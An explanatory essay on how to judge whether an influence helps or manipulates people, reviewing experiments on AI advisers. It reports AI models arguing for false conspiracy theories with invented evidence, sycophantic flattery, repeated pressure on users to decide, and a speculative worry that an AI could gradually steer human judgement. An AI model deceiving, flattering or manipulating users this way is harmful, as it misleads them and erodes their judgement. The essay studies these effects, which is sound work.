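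Having more time may not be the same as reflecting. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* compared people who had to answer moral questions quickly with people who had to wait before answering. On the shorter questions, the first group took about 7 seconds and the second about 17, and their judgements hardly differed. What people do with the time may matter more. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. The researcher should therefore give groups B and C something to do in the ten days, such as reading both contracts and writing down their reasons.

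### Telling people how the influence works

Ruth can't run four groups to check one piece of advice. A quicker test is to tell her what the influencer was trying to do and see whether the effect remains. Suppose the recruiter says only two places are left, and her inclination to leave rises from 40 to 55. A friend then explains that recruiters say this to hurry people. If her inclination falls back to 40, the sense of hurry caused the whole change.

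Some bad influences still work on people who know about them. The company might show her a film of one cheerful lunch in the laboratory. She may know that someone picked the happiest lunch of the year and still picture those faces whenever she thinks about the job.

Good influences can also fail the test. A doctor tells a frightened patient that 90 people in 100 survive an operation, and doesn't mention the other 10 because she expects this to help him think more calmly. When she explains this, he suspects her of hiding something and refuses an operation he would choose on reflection. Part of his reaction is a general dislike of being handled. A researcher could measure that part by giving other patients an equally long explanation of something harmless, such as why the doctor chose a quiet room, and seeing how much their judgements change.

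### Hearing the best reply

Humphrey and Kruse's subjects read only the argument against their own first choice, so their switches proved little. A better test would also present the other side and measure how much of the change remains. If the head teacher's appeal to conscience lowers Ruth's rating from 70 to 20, her friend might point out that the school will have until September to find a new chemistry teacher. If her rating then returns to 65, that suggests the appeal worked mainly by leaving out this fact.

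A persuader can prepare someone to dismiss the reply. If the recruiter has warned Ruth that her colleagues will invent reasons for her to stay because they envy her, each good reason they give will seem to prove him right. His effect on her will survive their reply, but so would almost any effect after such a warning. It will also survive if the best reply depends on something nobody in the conversation knows, such as a plan to close the laboratory.

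The opposite error occurs when a clever reply talks someone out of a true point. Ruth reads in the contract that staff must answer messages until nine. The recruiter says that nobody enforces the clause. Ruth can't check this, but she stops worrying, even though she was right to worry. "Best reply" can mean the soundest reply or the most effective one, and if it means the most effective, the test partly measures debating skill. It helps to let both sides answer each other until neither has anything new to say, and to choose at random which side speaks last.

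### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

If a technique would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion, its success is no evidence for the conclusion it supported, as with the recruiter's polished talk. A technique that works better for the truth does provide some evidence. Suppose a way of speaking convinces 60 per cent of listeners that the company's evenings are free when they are, but only 20 per cent when they aren't. A listener who began at 50 per cent and is now convinced should settle on

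0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 per cent.

When no independent fact can show which judgement is right, a researcher can still write two matching messages for opposite choices. These could be sad stories, one about an abandoned pupil to encourage staying and one about an exhausted teacher to encourage leaving. If each moves readers 20 points toward its side, a reader's decision depends on which story she read.

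Trustworthy sources seem to fail this test. A patient might believe his doctor whichever of two diagnoses she gave, but she will give only the one that the results support. The patient therefore needs to know how often she would use her authority for a false conclusion, and he needs her record to find out.

An influence can also work in only one direction for a bad reason. If Ruth's parents taught her to be ashamed of wanting money, an appeal to that shame can make her stay but could never make her leave. The appeal passes the test, but this result shows only what her parents taught her.

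### Waiting to see whether the effect lasts

Measuring how much of an effect lasts requires a later comparison with the group that heard no story. Suppose that six weeks after the constructed story raised ratings from 40 to 62, ratings average 54 among people who heard it and 43 among people who didn't. The remaining effect is the difference between those averages, 11 of the original 22 points. Comparing 54 with the original 40 would give 14, which wrongly includes the three points that ratings rose without the story.

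Lasting effects are not always good. If Ruth resigns because of a false promise and tells all her friends, she will have reasons to keep believing it that have nothing to do with whether it is true. The drug LSQ from the earlier example would easily pass a test of whether its effects last if it never wore off. A false belief can also last for life if nobody has occasion to check it.

Good effects fade too, often because people forget. In April, Ruth might read the clause about long hours, and by September remember only that the contract seemed fine. Researchers could show her the clause again to find out whether she forgot it or changed her mind. If her rating immediately returns to its April level, she had forgotten the reason.

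### Asking people afterwards, or asking them to pay

Approval afterwards is weak evidence for the same reason as the vampires' testimony: the influence may have produced it. People can also express approval without giving anything up. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) instead measured how much people would pay to keep receiving home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. These letters are nudges, attempts to change behaviour without changing prices or removing options.

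In the winter of 2014–15, about 10,000 gas customers in New York State received up to four reports. The last one came with a survey that offered choices, such as either $9 and four more reports or $10 and no more reports. Anyone who chose the reports in that example valued them at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to avoid the reports. The utility then sent cheques or reports according to the answers, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

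Households would pay an average of about $2.80 for a second year of the reports, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34 per cent preferred not to receive the reports even for free. When the survey reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours, the average fell by $0.69. Heavy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

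The 2016 working paper explains why the energy saved can't measure the benefit to the household. Allcott and Kessler suppose that a household uses energy up to the point where

f̂′(e) − μ = p.

Here f̂′(e) is what the household thinks one more unit of energy is worth when it already uses e units, p is the price, and μ is the guilt it feels for each unit. A report can reduce energy use by raising μ or, if the household had overestimated what the energy was worth to it, by correcting f̂′.

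The same metered saving can leave a household better or worse off. In a constructed example, a household cuts its use from 100 units to 90, as it would have if the price had risen by 20 cents per unit. If the report corrected a mistake, the household gains $1, because the ten units it gave up were worth on average 10 cents less than they cost. If there was no mistake and the report added 20 cents' worth of guilt per unit, the household loses $1 on the ten units it gave up and feels $18 worth of guilt about the 90 it still uses.

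The real reports raised overall welfare by $0.77 per household, according to J-PAL, whose figure includes the cost of the reports and the benefits to other people. Allcott and Kessler calculated that evaluations that left out the costs to recipients overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7.

Willingness to pay fails as a test when the influence makes people want more of it, as cigarettes do. It can also miss an influence that helped people but that they no longer need. Ruth would pay nothing to read the same contract twice, however much the first reading helped her. The energy reports largely avoid this problem because each new one contains fresh figures and tips. Rich households can also bid more than poor ones, so comparing bids doesn't show who endorses the reports more strongly.

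One way to test whether a nudge meets Sunstein's requirement that it leave people better off "as judged by themselves" is to see whether they pay to continue. Sunstein considers the requirement easy to apply when a person already has a clear aim, such as a driver following a navigation system, or admits to a self-control problem. He accepts that it gives no unique answer when the nudge itself shapes what the person will later prefer, as in the third row of the four-group table.

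Sugden thinks that the easy cases are rarer than Sunstein supposes. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. The usual argument for putting fruit first is that she would choose it if she had full information, attention and self-control. Sugden and his co-authors reply that someone with all three might still want whichever she saw first. Saying that one ought to eat better is also not the same as asking the cafeteria to rearrange its food.

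An experiment with four groups could show whether Sugden is right about a particular cafeteria. Customers would see either cake or fruit first, and would choose either with or without reflection. If the two groups that reflect make the same choices, customers have a settled preference that the display can help or hinder. If their choices still differ, nobody can claim that any display gives people what they really wanted.

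### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers who study manipulation have mostly focused on the influencer. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that people have ideals for their beliefs, desires and emotions. Roughly, beliefs should be true, desires should fit what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals. Iago does this to Othello by giving him a false belief about his wife and jealousy far out of proportion to the evidence.

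On Noggle's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer holds for the other person. A sincere conspiracy theorist who frightens Ruth about the drug industry may lead her far from the judgement she would reach on reflection without manipulating her, because he thinks fear is the right response. A recruiter who lies to her about the hours manipulates her even if she would have taken the job on reflection. The four-group comparison can't show whether an influencer is to blame, because that requires knowing their intentions and the comparison measures only where people end up.

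Rival accounts of manipulation focus on other features of the same cases, and several of the quick tests fit one account better than the others. On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Hearing the best reply can check for this, since a judgement that rests on reasons should respond to better ones. But Iago manipulates Othello by giving him evidence to reason about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which disclosure should expose, but sulking until someone gives in is manipulation in the open. Michael Klenk describes manipulators as careless about whether their methods reveal reasons to the other person. Arguing for the opposite conclusion tests for this carelessness, but a devoted parent can care a great deal about a child's reasons and still manipulate the child with guilt.

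No single test covers all of these cases, which is unsurprising because the accounts disagree about which cases are manipulation.

### Byrnes's doubt, and a test that comes in degrees

Manipulation may have no exact definition. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, starts from how people ordinarily use the word. Suppose Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it. We trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated you. If you press it for your own reasons, we trace the action only as far as your will, as if nothing had caused it. But every desire has causes, including upbringing, hormones and what you read that morning. The better an observer can predict you, the less sense it makes to stop at your will, and a sufficiently capable AI could predict people very well.

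Whether people approve of an influence also affects what they call it. Byrnes points out that people who are good at changing others' desires usually call this counsel or inspiration, and that the famous book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

He then looks for a replacement. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, had suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing a person's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms answered that the rule applies to ultimate values, not plans. An AI could tell you that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't tell you harrowing stories about pigs that change how much you care about pigs. As Harms concedes, the rule also forbids the kind of moral argument that many people would be glad to have heard.

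Another idea is an AI that supplies information without caring what people conclude. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult means noticing where the listener is confused and trying again. One commenter suggests the AI could aim for people to understand the arguments fully and leave the conclusion to them. Ruth's friends could do the same.

Byrnes also considers classing an influence as counsel if it brings a person closer to what they would conclude after ideal reflection, and as manipulation if it takes them further away. This is nearly the definition of movement used here. He thinks the idea is worth considering, but he doubts that the end of reflection is well defined and doesn't know how to give an AI such an abstract motive. He guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", a precise definition that would hold up when a powerful AI acted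 on it.

A commenter on the post describes a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that bears on the first doubt. An AI would act only if a person's future selves approved on the whole, including the selves who would exist if it had acted differently. Suppose an advertisement would make everyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips. Most of the future selves never saw it and would hate that world, so the AI wouldn't show it. This amounts to judging an influence by C as well as B. In the third row of the four-group table, equal weights put the standard midway between 42 and 61, at 51.5. The movement is then 11.5 − 10.5 = +1, which is too small to count as help or harm. Slightly different weights would change the sign, and the commenter admits that the weights are hard to choose.

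The most direct reply to Byrnes is that people can decide for themselves what counts as manipulation. One commenter would tell an AI not to do anything he would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that he could object. Another commenter answers that an AI with its own aims could keep him from asking the awkward question, and that each step might look acceptable to him by the time he reached it. Byrnes similarly worries that an AI could gradually shift human judgement in general over the years.

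These objections are serious for an AI that searches for ways around a definition. Someone who wants to know whether one story helped a group of teachers can use a looser standard, because people can move more or less far towards judgements they would endorse on reflection, and the quick tests only need to be right more often than not. A researcher could measure the tests' accuracy. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that four-group comparisons have shown 50 influences to be helpful and 50 to be harmful, leaving out inconclusive results.

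| Test passed | Helpful influences | Harmful influences | Chance that an influence which passes is helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 67 per cent |
| Opposite conclusion | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 75 per cent |
| Both, if the tests were independent | 24 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 86 per cent |
| Both, as counted | 24 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 75 per cent |

In this example, the harmful influences that pass one test tend to pass the other, so passing both is no more reassuring than passing the second alone. A researcher could learn this only by counting. The percentages would hold only for influences like those in the sample. If the recruiter learned which tests Ruth was using, he could choose from the eight harmful influences that pass both.

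## What AI advice has done to people's judgements in experiments

Several research teams have had people talk to large language models, such as ChatGPT, and measured how their judgements changed. None ran the full four-group comparison, but some ran one or two of the quicker tests. On factual questions, the correct answer can also stand in for the judgement people would reach on reflection, which nobody measured. If Ruth asks whether the drug company's staff work late, she would presumably settle on the correct answer once she had seen the records.

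### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss conspiracy theories with ChatGPT. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that belief in the theories fell by 20 per cent on average after a short exchange, and that the drop had not changed significantly two months later. In experiments of this kind, people who talk to the AI about something unrelated barely change their beliefs.

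The effect lasted, but false beliefs can last too, and the AI had argued on only one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested arguments on both sides. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and people then rated their belief again. The table gives the average change in points.

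| Model | People | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | as above | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | as above | −18.5 | +20.9 |

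An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so the changes in the last column mostly moved people further from the truth. GPT-4o was about equally good at arguing for and against the theories until the researchers told it to be accurate. A conversation with an AI that is allowed to lie therefore fails the test of arguing for the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

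Participants who had heard the AI argue for a theory were then told that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The AI's invented evidence raised this person's confidence to 99 per cent, and the correction lowered it to 10 per cent. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth, corrections reversed the effect of arguing for the theories but left the effect of arguing against them in place.

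This is about as close as any experiment on AI advice has come to checking whether an influence lasts once people hear the best reply, and the result favours the true side. But the correction also told people they had been deceived, and some may have abandoned the theory because they resented that. For people who had heard the case against a theory, the second conversation corrected the AI's false statements, which is a milder challenge than a believer's best argument. The corrections also came immediately, whereas outside an experiment someone might hold the belief for years before hearing one.

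The instruction to be accurate reduced false claims in support of the theories from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. In about one in seven conversations, the AI did not end up promoting the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against the theory, and belief fell. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as the standard model's. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as the drug company would if it showed Ruth a film of one happy lunch. Without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking each statement is therefore useful but doesn't show whether the whole argument is misleading.

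People's opinions of the AI were little help in telling good influence from bad. In the first two experiments, they thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories had stronger arguments, gave them more new information, and was less adversarial. A combined analysis of all four experiments found a small difference in the other direction, so this preference may not be general, but people could not have used the ratings to identify the lying AI in either case.

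In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued in favour, it rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, although both models had raised private belief considerably. People may post only what they expect to stand by, because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. If so, willingness to post is a rough measure of endorsement, and a better one than ratings of the AI, although nobody in the experiment had to post anything.

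AI models can rebut well-known conspiracy theories partly because their training data contains years of other people's investigations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tests newer conspiracy theories, about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Short conversations reduced belief in these too, and there were some signs that the effect carried over to how people later judged related events.

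### Many claims, true or false

On most political questions, the facts don't settle what someone should conclude, so researchers can't use the truth as a stand-in for what people would endorse on reflection, and have mostly measured persuasion. Earlier work by Kobi Hackenburg and others had suggested that AI persuades best by supplying information, and that conversations with more checkable claims change people's minds more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than it did after a chat about a neutral topic.

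| Persuader | Rise in agreement, points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (several models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the ten positions they expected to argue best and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. None of the human persuaders did clearly better than the AI.

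Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Accuracy seemed to matter much less. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This suggests that people who can't tell true claims from false ones will often be persuaded as much by either.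 These findings are correlations, and the AI's accuracy varied widely between models, but they fit what Costello and colleagues found when they let the AI lie.

In the theorem about free information, Ruth learns something for certain and updates on it correctly. A person who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check them and may struggle to decide which ones are important, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will bring her closer to her reflective judgement. If most of the claims are accurate and fairly chosen, she may still end up better informed. But the AI argued for only one side of each question, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would have remained if people had also read a reply from the other side.

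In September 2026, the researchers asked participants for their views again. Among the 2,782 who answered, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Some people may have thought the issue over and gone back to their earlier view, which would count against the AI's influence. Others may have forgotten the arguments.

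In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children, after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. When people faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. A donation shows that someone acted on what they heard, but not that they would endorse the decision on reflection. If people had come to care more about the charity, we might expect them to have given more the second time too.

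### A recommendation with or without reasons

Landes and colleagues used everyday moral dilemmas to test whether people who follow advice are deferring or convinced by the reasons. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200 and then find you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from self-interest to altruism.

In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but some people believed the author was a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read altruistic advice gave answers about 13 points more altruistic than those who read self-interested advice. Believing the adviser was human made no detectable difference, although people rated the supposedly human adviser as more reliable.

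The second study, with 490 people, gave some of them a good reason to distrust the AI. Before advising on the dilemma, the AI answered questions the participants had written themselves. Some people got a version that gave useful answers, and the others got an absurd version, which told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try interpretive dance and buy three varieties of potted plant. People rated the absurd version about 70 points lower, but its advice on the dilemma moved them just as far. In averages calculated from the study's statistical model, self-interested advice from either version shifted answers about 18 points towards self-interest.

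Both studies therefore included advice for opposite conclusions, and both kinds moved people. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have had the same reflective judgement on average. Advice that pulled one group towards altruism and the other towards self-interest can't have brought both averages closer to that judgement. The earlier experiment with arguments for and against the sure-thing principle had the same problem, but its participants at least had to read an argument. In these two studies, it was not clear whether the arguments made any difference.

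The third study tested this with 663 people, using only self-interested advice. One group saw the recommendation with sensible reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for training. A second group saw the recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma. A third group read that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply, and that mythical squirrels predict fame for anyone who holds out for more.

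People who got no reasons moved 7 points towards self-interest. The published averages imply that those who got good reasons moved about 10, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups. The absurd reasons backfired and moved people 7 points towards altruism. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough", without necessarily being convinced by the case for it. They also cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which a short justification did not make AI advice on a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive.

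This is good evidence that people sometimes defer, but it doesn't show that reasons have no effect. The study could easily have missed an effect of a few points, and the dilemmas were simple enough for people to see the main reasons themselves. The supposedly neutral description repeated that the laptop could fetch $100 more, which is the main reason for selling it online, so a participant might have thought about the money again and changed her mind without deferring to anyone. Reasons would probably matter more for someone like Ruth if they included a fact she didn't know, such as the clause about answering messages until nine.

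Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, approached the same distinction by letting people choose their adviser. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and built three advisers for each of them. In one of the eight dilemmas, you could go to your friend Maya's party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranks caring for friends above achievement, the advisers would say roughly this:

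| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, different decision | Stay at home | You can care for Maya better if you don't overextend yourself | 40 per cent |
| Same values, same decision | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31 per cent |
| Different values, same decision | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29 per cent |

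People who choose the first adviser might be looking for the best case against their own inclination, stated in terms they accept. That would be a useful habit for anyone trying to reach their reflective judgement. But the researchers inferred which decision a person's values favoured and did not ask what the person would do. Someone who cares a lot about friends might still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the first adviser agreed with her. Two of the three advisers also recommended the same decision and together got 60 per cent of the choices, so people who preferred that recommendation may have been divided between them.

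Preferences changed when people picked advisers for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or replying to an apology. The first adviser lost its lead. The share of people who refused to use any adviser rose as the AI's role grew, from 12 per cent when they would only consult it to 38 per cent when it would act for them. Participants with stronger values were more likely to refuse its advice or drafts. They seem to have wanted help with thinking more than they wanted to hand over the decision, but the study recorded only which adviser people preferred, not whether the advice made them reconsider.

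### Advisers that agree

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports that in experiments by Cheng and co-authors, sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. If Ruth complained about the head teacher to a sycophantic AI, it might tell her she had every right to be furious. She would become more confident that she was right without learning anything about why he promoted someone else.

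That is a bad sign, because her reflection procedure would include his side of the story. But users are sometimes right about their conflicts, and an apology can be a mistake. To show that agreement moved people away from their reflective judgement, a researcher would need to ask what they thought after hearing from the other person in the conflict.

Cheng and co-authors also reported that AI systems are more sycophantic than people. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human replies in that comparison came mostly from Reddit, a discussion site where users expect to argue. Their own experiment compared AI and human advice in matched conversations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision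 with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

The AI was indeed more agreeable. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. The AI never challenged anyone outright, and the humans hardly ever did. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them, whether AI or human, also tended to find that adviser less manipulative.

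But the donations did not differ significantly. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The advice rated as more convincing evidently did not change decisions more. Still, given these figures, the AI could have lowered average donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised them by about £1. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, and a few people in both advice groups changed their planned donation by more than £50.

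The AI may have had so little effect because it accommodated people. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser that adjusts to what you already think is unlikely to move you far in any direction, and it won't correct you if your first thought was a mistake.

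In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the AI raised donations by more than a fifth of the available money. The researchers had told it to persuade people to give and specified which kind of facts to use, whereas Maier and colleagues had told it only to discuss the decision and stay on topic. The amounts at stake also differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. But whether AI changes people's donations probably depends on what it is trying to do.

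### Asking a hesitant person to decide

An adviser can also influence people just by asking questions. In a trial by Soh and colleagues, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers. Half talked with a GPT-4o agent, and the rest answered nearly identical questions in writing. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the agent ended up somewhat less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers.

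Both groups spent the four days reflecting, so the trial compared two ways of reflecting and can't show which gave the better answer. A 25-year-old who becomes less sure of her plans may have been too sure before, and on reflection she might endorse leaving some options open. The effects were also small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation for commitment and doubt.

Nepal and colleagues went through all 17,930 messages in the conversations. In the larger study, the agent was instructed to avoid validating everything automatically and to ask gently challenging questions. But it challenged people in 1.2 per cent of its messages and praised them in about half, at much the same rate whether they were exploring an idea, describing a problem or barely answering.

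Nepal and colleagues expected that so much flattery might do harm, but found no link between praise and any later outcome after adjusting for how doubtful people were at the start. This doesn't contradict Cheng and co-authors, because Nepal and colleagues measured praise and reassurance and could not judge whether the agent had endorsed a bad career plan.

The agent's habit of asking people to decide was more worrying. One participant, asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better, said a combination of both. The agent praised this answer and then asked which one felt like the right next step. The participant replied, roughly, "I guess reaching out first, maybe next week." People avoided deciding in 15 per cent of their answers to such requests, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of them then committed to something, but they worded these commitments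 with less certainty than other commitments (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with about 4.3).

People reported more doubt at the end when the agent had asked them to decide more often. Among the 107 people with complete data, one standard deviation more of these requests was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. This was the only one of 32 associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it was not significant in the smaller study. The researchers adjusted for doubt at the start but did not assign the requests at random. An indecisive person would prompt the agent to ask again and might have ended up doubtful anyway.

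The weak commitments are still informative. If Ruth says on the fifth day that she wants to think about both jobs for longer, and her friend keeps asking until she names one, her answer may mostly reflect a wish to end the conversation. Recording it as her provisional judgement would mistake an effect of the repeated questions for her view. A paper form avoids this problem because the question appears only once and nobody presses the person if they leave it open.

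Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent that asks questions but refuses to give advice and doesn't request a decision. It ran on Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model. The 128 participants were facing real choices, such as whether to change jobs, move abroad or have a child. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to the agent for at least ten turns.

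The agent sorts a person's thoughts into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (facts and constraints) and experiential ones (lessons from the past). It gives each thought one point, plus another for every detail that supports it. Suppose Ruth lists three external thoughts about the new job, with four supporting details between them, and says only that she is angry with the head teacher. Her scores are then

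external: 3 + 4 = 7; internal: 1 + 0 = 1; experiential: 0.

The agent might ask whether she has ever left a job before, because she has said nothing about experience, or it might ask her to say more about the anger, her least developed thought. It chooses at random, with set probabilities, between raising a new topic and exploring one she has already mentioned, and it updates the scores after every answer.

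A second group used the same model with general instructions to broaden and deepen their thinking, but without the scoring. Both groups mostly agreed that the agent helped them elaborate. In the group with scoring, 72 per cent agreed that the agent's questions helped them bring together "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 per cent in the group without scoring. The group with scoring also used more emotional and intuitive language, while the other group used mostly analytical language.

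It is hard to know what these results mean for people's decisions. Some of the scripted questions are about what a person's heart wants or what emotions come up, so more emotional language in the answers is to be expected. The study included no decision task and no follow-up. The scoring might have helped someone notice a consideration that would change her mind, or made her talk about feelings she had already sensibly set aside.

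### Sorting the findings

The table sorts these influences by what the tests have shown so far. "Toward" and "away" refer to the judgements people would endorse on reflection. For conspiracy theories, truth is used as a stand-in for those judgements.

| Evidence | Influence | Tests run | Main tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward | Mostly accurate arguments against false conspiracy theories | Opposite conclusion, correction, follow-up after two months, willingness to post | The best reply from a believer; reflection with and without the conversation |
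| Away | Arguments for false conspiracy theories | Opposite conclusion, disclosure and correction together, willingness to post | Whether the belief lasts without a correction |
| Away for at least some people | Brief moral recommendations from an AI | Opposite conclusion, removing the reasons | Best reply, later follow-up, time to reflect |
| Possibly away | Agreement with the user's side of a conflict | Effects on certainty and willingness to make peace | The judgement after hearing the other side |
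| Possibly away | Repeated requests to decide | Comparison with a written form, follow-up after a month | Random assignment of the requests |
| Persuasion only | Political conversations and charity appeals | Later follow-up, real donations | Opposite conclusion, best reply |
| No clear change in decisions | Open-ended advice about a donation | Comparison with human advice and with none | Later follow-up, time to reflect |
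| Not measured | Advisers that share a person's values; questions that fill gaps in her thinking | Choice of adviser; language and ratings | Any effect on a decision |

The first row is about the content of the conversations. Talking to an AI could itself belong in either of the first two rows, since the same model produced both effects. The case for the first row therefore depends on the accuracy of what the AI said and on the corrections, which undid the false arguments but not the true ones. It also assumes that people want true beliefs about these theories. Most probably do, but someone may value a theory mainly for the company of others who believe it.

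It is harder to tell whether moral advice moves people towards judgements they would endorse on reflection. If people followed only the advice that suited them, those who moved towards altruism or self-interest may have been the ones who would have ended up there on reflection. But the second study's averages moved a long way towards self-interest even when the adviser had just recommended potted plants, and nobody has shown that the people who moved that way would have done so on reflection.

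## Training and instructing an AI adviser to serve the reflective judgement

The advisers in those experiments flattered people, pressed them to decide, or argued for whichever side the researchers chose. Habits like flattery come largely from training. A developer has a model write several replies to a request, gets a score for each, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. When the scores come from people, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What the adviser learns depends on who gives the scores and when.

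### One request, four ways to score it

Suppose Ruth describes the job offer to an AI adviser and asks whether to accept. The adviser might reply warmly that she has earned this after twelve years, and that the head teacher has shown how little the school values her. Or it might reply more plainly, pointing out the clause about answering messages until nine and suggesting that she talk to two of the company's chemists and ask to start after the exams.

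The easiest score to collect is Ruth's immediate approval, which takes her a few seconds and catches obvious failures, such as a reply about the wrong job. But she is still angry, so she may well prefer the warm reply. Scoring by immediate approval also rewards flattery, confidence, and leaving out anything she can't check. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and co-authors that people rate sycophantic models as better and trust them more.

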